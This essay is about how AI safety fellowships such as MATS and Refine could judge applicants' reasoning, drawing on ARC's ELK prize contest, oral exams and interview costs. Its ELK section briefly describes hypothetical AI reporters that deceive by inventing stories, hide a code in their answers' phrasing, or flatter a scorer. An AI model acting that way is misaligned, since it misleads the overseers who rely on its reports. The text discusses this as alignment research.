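The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* did not require a full solution. The center had published a list of counterexamples, each describing a way the predictor and the world might be that would make a training method fail. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it handled all of them, so that the judges needed a new counterexample to break it. When the judges published a new one, later entries had to handle that too.

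According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800. One line of attack went roughly as follows:

1. Some entrants noticed that a reporter that repeats what a viewer would believe gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more.
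2. The judges replied that a reporter could get variety by making things up. It could use the predictor's internal state like a dice roll to pick any story that fits the video. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best of these proposals got an honorable mention.
3. Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Answers picked at random would be much harder to use.
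4. The judges replied that the reporter could hide a code in the phrasing of its answers. They thought this was nearly always possible, so these proposals also got only an honorable mention.
5. Some entrants restricted the phrasing and required the answers to be consistent with each other. The judges had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in details that nothing else pins down, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes.

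These were mostly different people's proposals, but a mentor can have the same exchange with one applicant. In the invented case above, the mentor might point out that a system could raise today's score by flattering the scorer. A poor revision would say that a "sufficiently myopic" system wouldn't do this. A good one would narrow the claim to say that scoring answers separately removes one reason to lie, but something else must deal with flattery.

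Prose counted for little in the contest. Entrants could email a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track, and they submitted proposals in a shared document so that the judges could ask questions. A vague idea was acceptable if it came with a new counterexample that defeated it. Other proposals had to be precise enough for the judges to see how to carry out the training. So clarity still mattered, and one of the center's standard replies to outlines was that it couldn't easily understand the proposal.

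The contest judges also rewarded ideas that were new only to the entrant. They had already considered most of the approaches in some form, and they wrote that they had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. They still paid for good ones because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. According to Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for the center, which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

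The center's standards were imperfect. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls", slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and mistakes that it had no time to correct. It also warned that not winning a prize was weak evidence of a proposal's value. Entrants could also disagree with a verdict. In the LessWrong discussion of the contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough proposals and asked the center to explain why it thought its existing counterexamples already covered them. The entries were probably not anonymous, since people shared their documents directly with the judges, so reputation could have influenced the close calls.

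The center wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so any coherent story in which a method failed counted against it. This way of judging is also less suited to the many conceptual claims about what is likely. For example, some machine-learning researchers expect a system trained to be honest early on to stay honest, because small updates are enough to preserve honesty. The judges' counterexample was a predictor that develops an entirely new way of forecasting, for which learning dishonest answers might be simpler than extending the honest ones. The counterexample shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but not how often it would fail.

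The method also fails when the mentor can't think of a case that breaks a bad proposal, and a counterexample can itself be mistaken. The judges said they weren't sure that the computation needed for one of their counterexamples was feasible.

This takes a lot of work from both applicants and mentors. One entrant estimated that reading the report and developing proposals had taken 20 to 30 hours. Finding a new flaw in each of 200 arguments would be exhausting for a mentor, but many proposals are similar. The center covered about 90% of them with fewer than 20 groups of ideas, so one good counterexample can often answer many applicants. MATS has also taught this style of work to its fellows, and *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* includes "builder/breaker methodology" in a description of the curriculum.

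### Hiding or discounting the prose

The judges described each group of proposals in their own words on the results page, so readers can compare the ideas without seeing the entrants' prose. But the judges had read the originals first, so the contest doesn't show whether judging restated entries would have changed who won.

The simplest way for a mentor to discount the prose is to mark the argument and the style separately, then rank applicants by the argument mark. The essay-marking experiments suggest this isn't enough, because spelling mistakes usually lowered the marks even when markers were supposed to judge only the content.

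Narrow questions would probably work better than broad ones. Asking whether the answer describes a case in which the claim would be false leaves much less room for a general impression than asking how rigorous the argument is out of 5, and a second reader can check the result. Russell and Tao's training session for markers took a similar approach by having them count errors.

A program could also rewrite every answer in the same plain style, so that mentors never see the original's smooth sentences or grammar mistakes. This should change some rankings, since simpler wording alone made authors seem more intelligent to Oppenheimer's readers. Rewriting 200 answers by hand at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, but a language model could do it in minutes.

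The rewriter may improve the ideas as well as the prose. If 20 of the 200 answers contain a real idea and the rewriter supplies a missing step in 10% of the other 180, the mentor would see 18 arguments that look sound only because of the rewriting, almost as many as the 20 real ones. A rewriter could also cut a clumsy qualification that was the most original part of an answer.

The program could send each applicant the plain version to approve, which would catch omissions but fewer improvements, because few applicants would object to a rewrite that made their ideas better. A better check would be to have someone compare a sample of, say, 30 originals with their rewrites and count the claims the rewriter added or dropped. Even a perfect rewrite would still contain any ideas the applicant had borrowed from a chatbot or a friend.

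### Questioning the author

Someone who has worked out an argument usually knows things about it that are not on the page. A mentor could ask the applicant in the invented case why training should score single answers rather than whole conversations. The applicant might say that they tried whole conversations first, but realised that a lie in the first answer could then raise the final score. Someone who took the argument from a chatbot would have to invent a reason on the spot. Changing an assumption also works well, because applicants can't easily prepare for it. The mentor might ask what would happen if the system could leave notes for itself between answers.

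Some universities have responded to AI with the same method. Fortune (2026) reports that a small but growing number in the United States run workshops on oral exams for teaching staff, and that interest has grown since ChatGPT's release.

Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, became suspicious when written assignments in a new course read like a consultant's memo after three rounds of editing. According to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*, he and a co-instructor began calling on students in class and found the results "illuminating". He then had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for $15, or about 42 cents each. The exams exposed gaps in the students' knowledge and in his own teaching. A weak spoken answer therefore doesn't prove that a student cheated, because the teacher may not have explained the point properly.

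Oral exams can also be inconsistent. The Conversation (2026) describes a study of Norwegian secondary schools in which students' opening presentations lasted 5 to 16 minutes and the discussions afterwards lasted 7 to 23 minutes. In a follow-up study, the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. The article adds that students can use AI to rehearse convincing answers, and that some who understand the subject well need more time to express it. This would often be true of second-language applicants.

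Interviews at MATS seem to vary just as much. MATS says most streams interview applicants in the final stages. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the summer 2024 program describes 12 interview invitations, which led to five offers. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one lasted 75. Mentors most often asked for research ideas on a question they planned to study, and they frequently followed up to make the ideas more concrete. Some mentors only answered the applicant's questions. The applicant says this experience was unusual.

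*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes another single case. The applicant, who joined an OpenAI stream in autumn 2026 after one 25-minute interview, gave a prepared presentation on a paper, and then the interviewer brought up their written answer. They had written it several weeks earlier and admit to being caught "a bit flat-footed". A mentor who takes every hesitation as evidence of a borrowed idea would therefore reject some honest people. It would help to tell applicants that they will have to discuss their answers and to let them reread them first.

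Interviews also favor fluent speakers over hesitant ones, much as written work favors good writers. The experiment on choosing partners suggests that a confident manner can remain appealing on video even after a poor result. A second mentor could therefore judge a transcript with names and pauses removed, which would preserve the applicant's reasons but not their calm voice. Applicants could also read a chatbot's replies off the screen during a video call, though an interviewer could make this harder by changing the assumptions and asking quick follow-up questions.

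### What it would cost to question 200 applicants

Suppose one stream receives 200 applications, close to the average for summer 2026, and a mentor needs 10 minutes to read each one. Each interview takes the mentor 40 minutes: 5 to reread the application, 25 to talk, and 10 to write notes and a score.

| Applicants interviewed | Reading | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 33 hours | 133 hours | 167 hours |
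| Best 40 | 33 hours | 27 hours | 60 hours |
| Best 9 | 33 hours | 6 hours | 39 hours |

Interviewing everyone would take one mentor more than four 40-hour weeks, which is hardly feasible for someone who will accept a few fellows. The last row matches an invitation the MATS 6.0 applicant mentions from a mentor who was interviewing 9 of 200 candidates and could accept one. Live questioning can correct the mentor's first impression of those 9, but not of the other 191. If the first reading favoured smooth prose, the interviews would mostly show which of the smooth writers had ideas.

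Programs could estimate how many good applicants they lose this way by interviewing a few rejected applicants at random. MATS turned down 1,399 people before the mentor stage in summer 2026. If each of its 46 streams interviewed three of them, each stream would spend two hours and MATS would have 138 interviews. The interviewers should not know who had been rejected. If 7 of the 138 did as well as the people on the shortlist, MATS could estimate that it had turned away about 70 such applicants, with a plausible range from 35 to 140, compared with the 126 offers it made. If none did as well, that would mean the early stages lose few good people.

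### Watching someone reason for weeks

Someone who develops an argument over a month leaves behind earlier versions and abandoned ideas. In the invented case, the first week's note would propose scoring whole conversations, the second would explain why that fails, and the third would suggest scoring single answers. Such a record is good evidence that the applicant did the thinking. A chatbot could invent one all at once, but it is harder to fake if the mentor objects to each note and the next note has to address the objection.

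Refine, a small program the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, came close to this arrangement. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, wanted people who would develop radically different approaches to conceptual alignment research. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that the mentorship available at the time focused on a few existing directions. Refine offered little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' ideas. It also held regular days for writing blog posts, and LessWrong's topic page *Refine* includes a set of short pieces that one person wrote on the third of these days.

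*What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) is Shimi's report on the first cohort of Conjecture's Refine program. The five participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had ended with a deep understanding of the problem. He notes that there was also negative feedback, and that some participants already worked in alignment. But he scored the program 0 out of 5 on its original goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though these weren't radically different from existing work. One was still developing an approach, one had moved towards building up the field, and one felt they needed to learn more first.

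He concluded that selection should push hard for four traits:

- They want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible.
- They can tolerate the emotional and financial difficulties of independent research.
- They generate their own ideas.
- They can make mistakes and update.

Most participants did well on these traits, but Shimi thought each had at least one to improve. A reader can learn very little about the last two from an application answer, but a good deal from five posts and a few months of discussion. That is the best argument for watching people reason over time, although the evidence comes from a single program.

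The score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 45% of such people would succeed, a group of five would include no successes about 5% of the time. Shimi also made the judgment only weeks after the program ended, when a new approach to alignment would hardly have had time to develop. He had chosen and advised the participants himself, and he had come to doubt the goal he was judging them on.

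The MATS 6.0 applicant also produced several pieces of reasoning over about four weeks, spending 31 hours on written questions for 13 mentors, follow-up questions for others and the interviews. But each mentor ranked candidates separately, and probably saw mainly the answers and interview from their own stream. If mentors had shared brief notes, they could have seen whether an objection raised in one interview changed what the applicant said in the next.

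The two MATS applicants drew different conclusions about how much the writing mattered. The 2024 applicant got interviews with only 3 of the 13 mentors whose questions they had answered, and accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had skipped. They concluded that the written answers counted for less than they had thought. Mentors were most interested in two technical projects on the applicant's résumé, and asked less about a more conceptual survey paper on AI deception. The 2026 applicant had no AI safety experience to show, and had the impression that an essay was the main reason they got an interview.

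Mentors who can see relevant past work can rely on it, while those who can't have to rely on the text. Writing may therefore count most for newcomers, and probably even more for those in conceptual research, who can't point to a working experiment. Several dated notes, kept with the mentor's objections to them, would give these newcomers the beginnings of a track record. MATS also treats strong references from researchers and professors as an important sign, and a good referee has often watched the applicant reason for months. But a newcomer from outside a research university may not know anyone who could write such a reference.

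Watching people over weeks takes too much mentor time to do for a whole applicant pool. If a mentor spent 15 minutes a week on each person for four weeks, 200 applicants would take 200 hours and 10 would take 10 hours. A paid trial for a shortlist is therefore more realistic. Without payment, the trial would favour applicants who can afford to spend a month on work that may lead nowhere.
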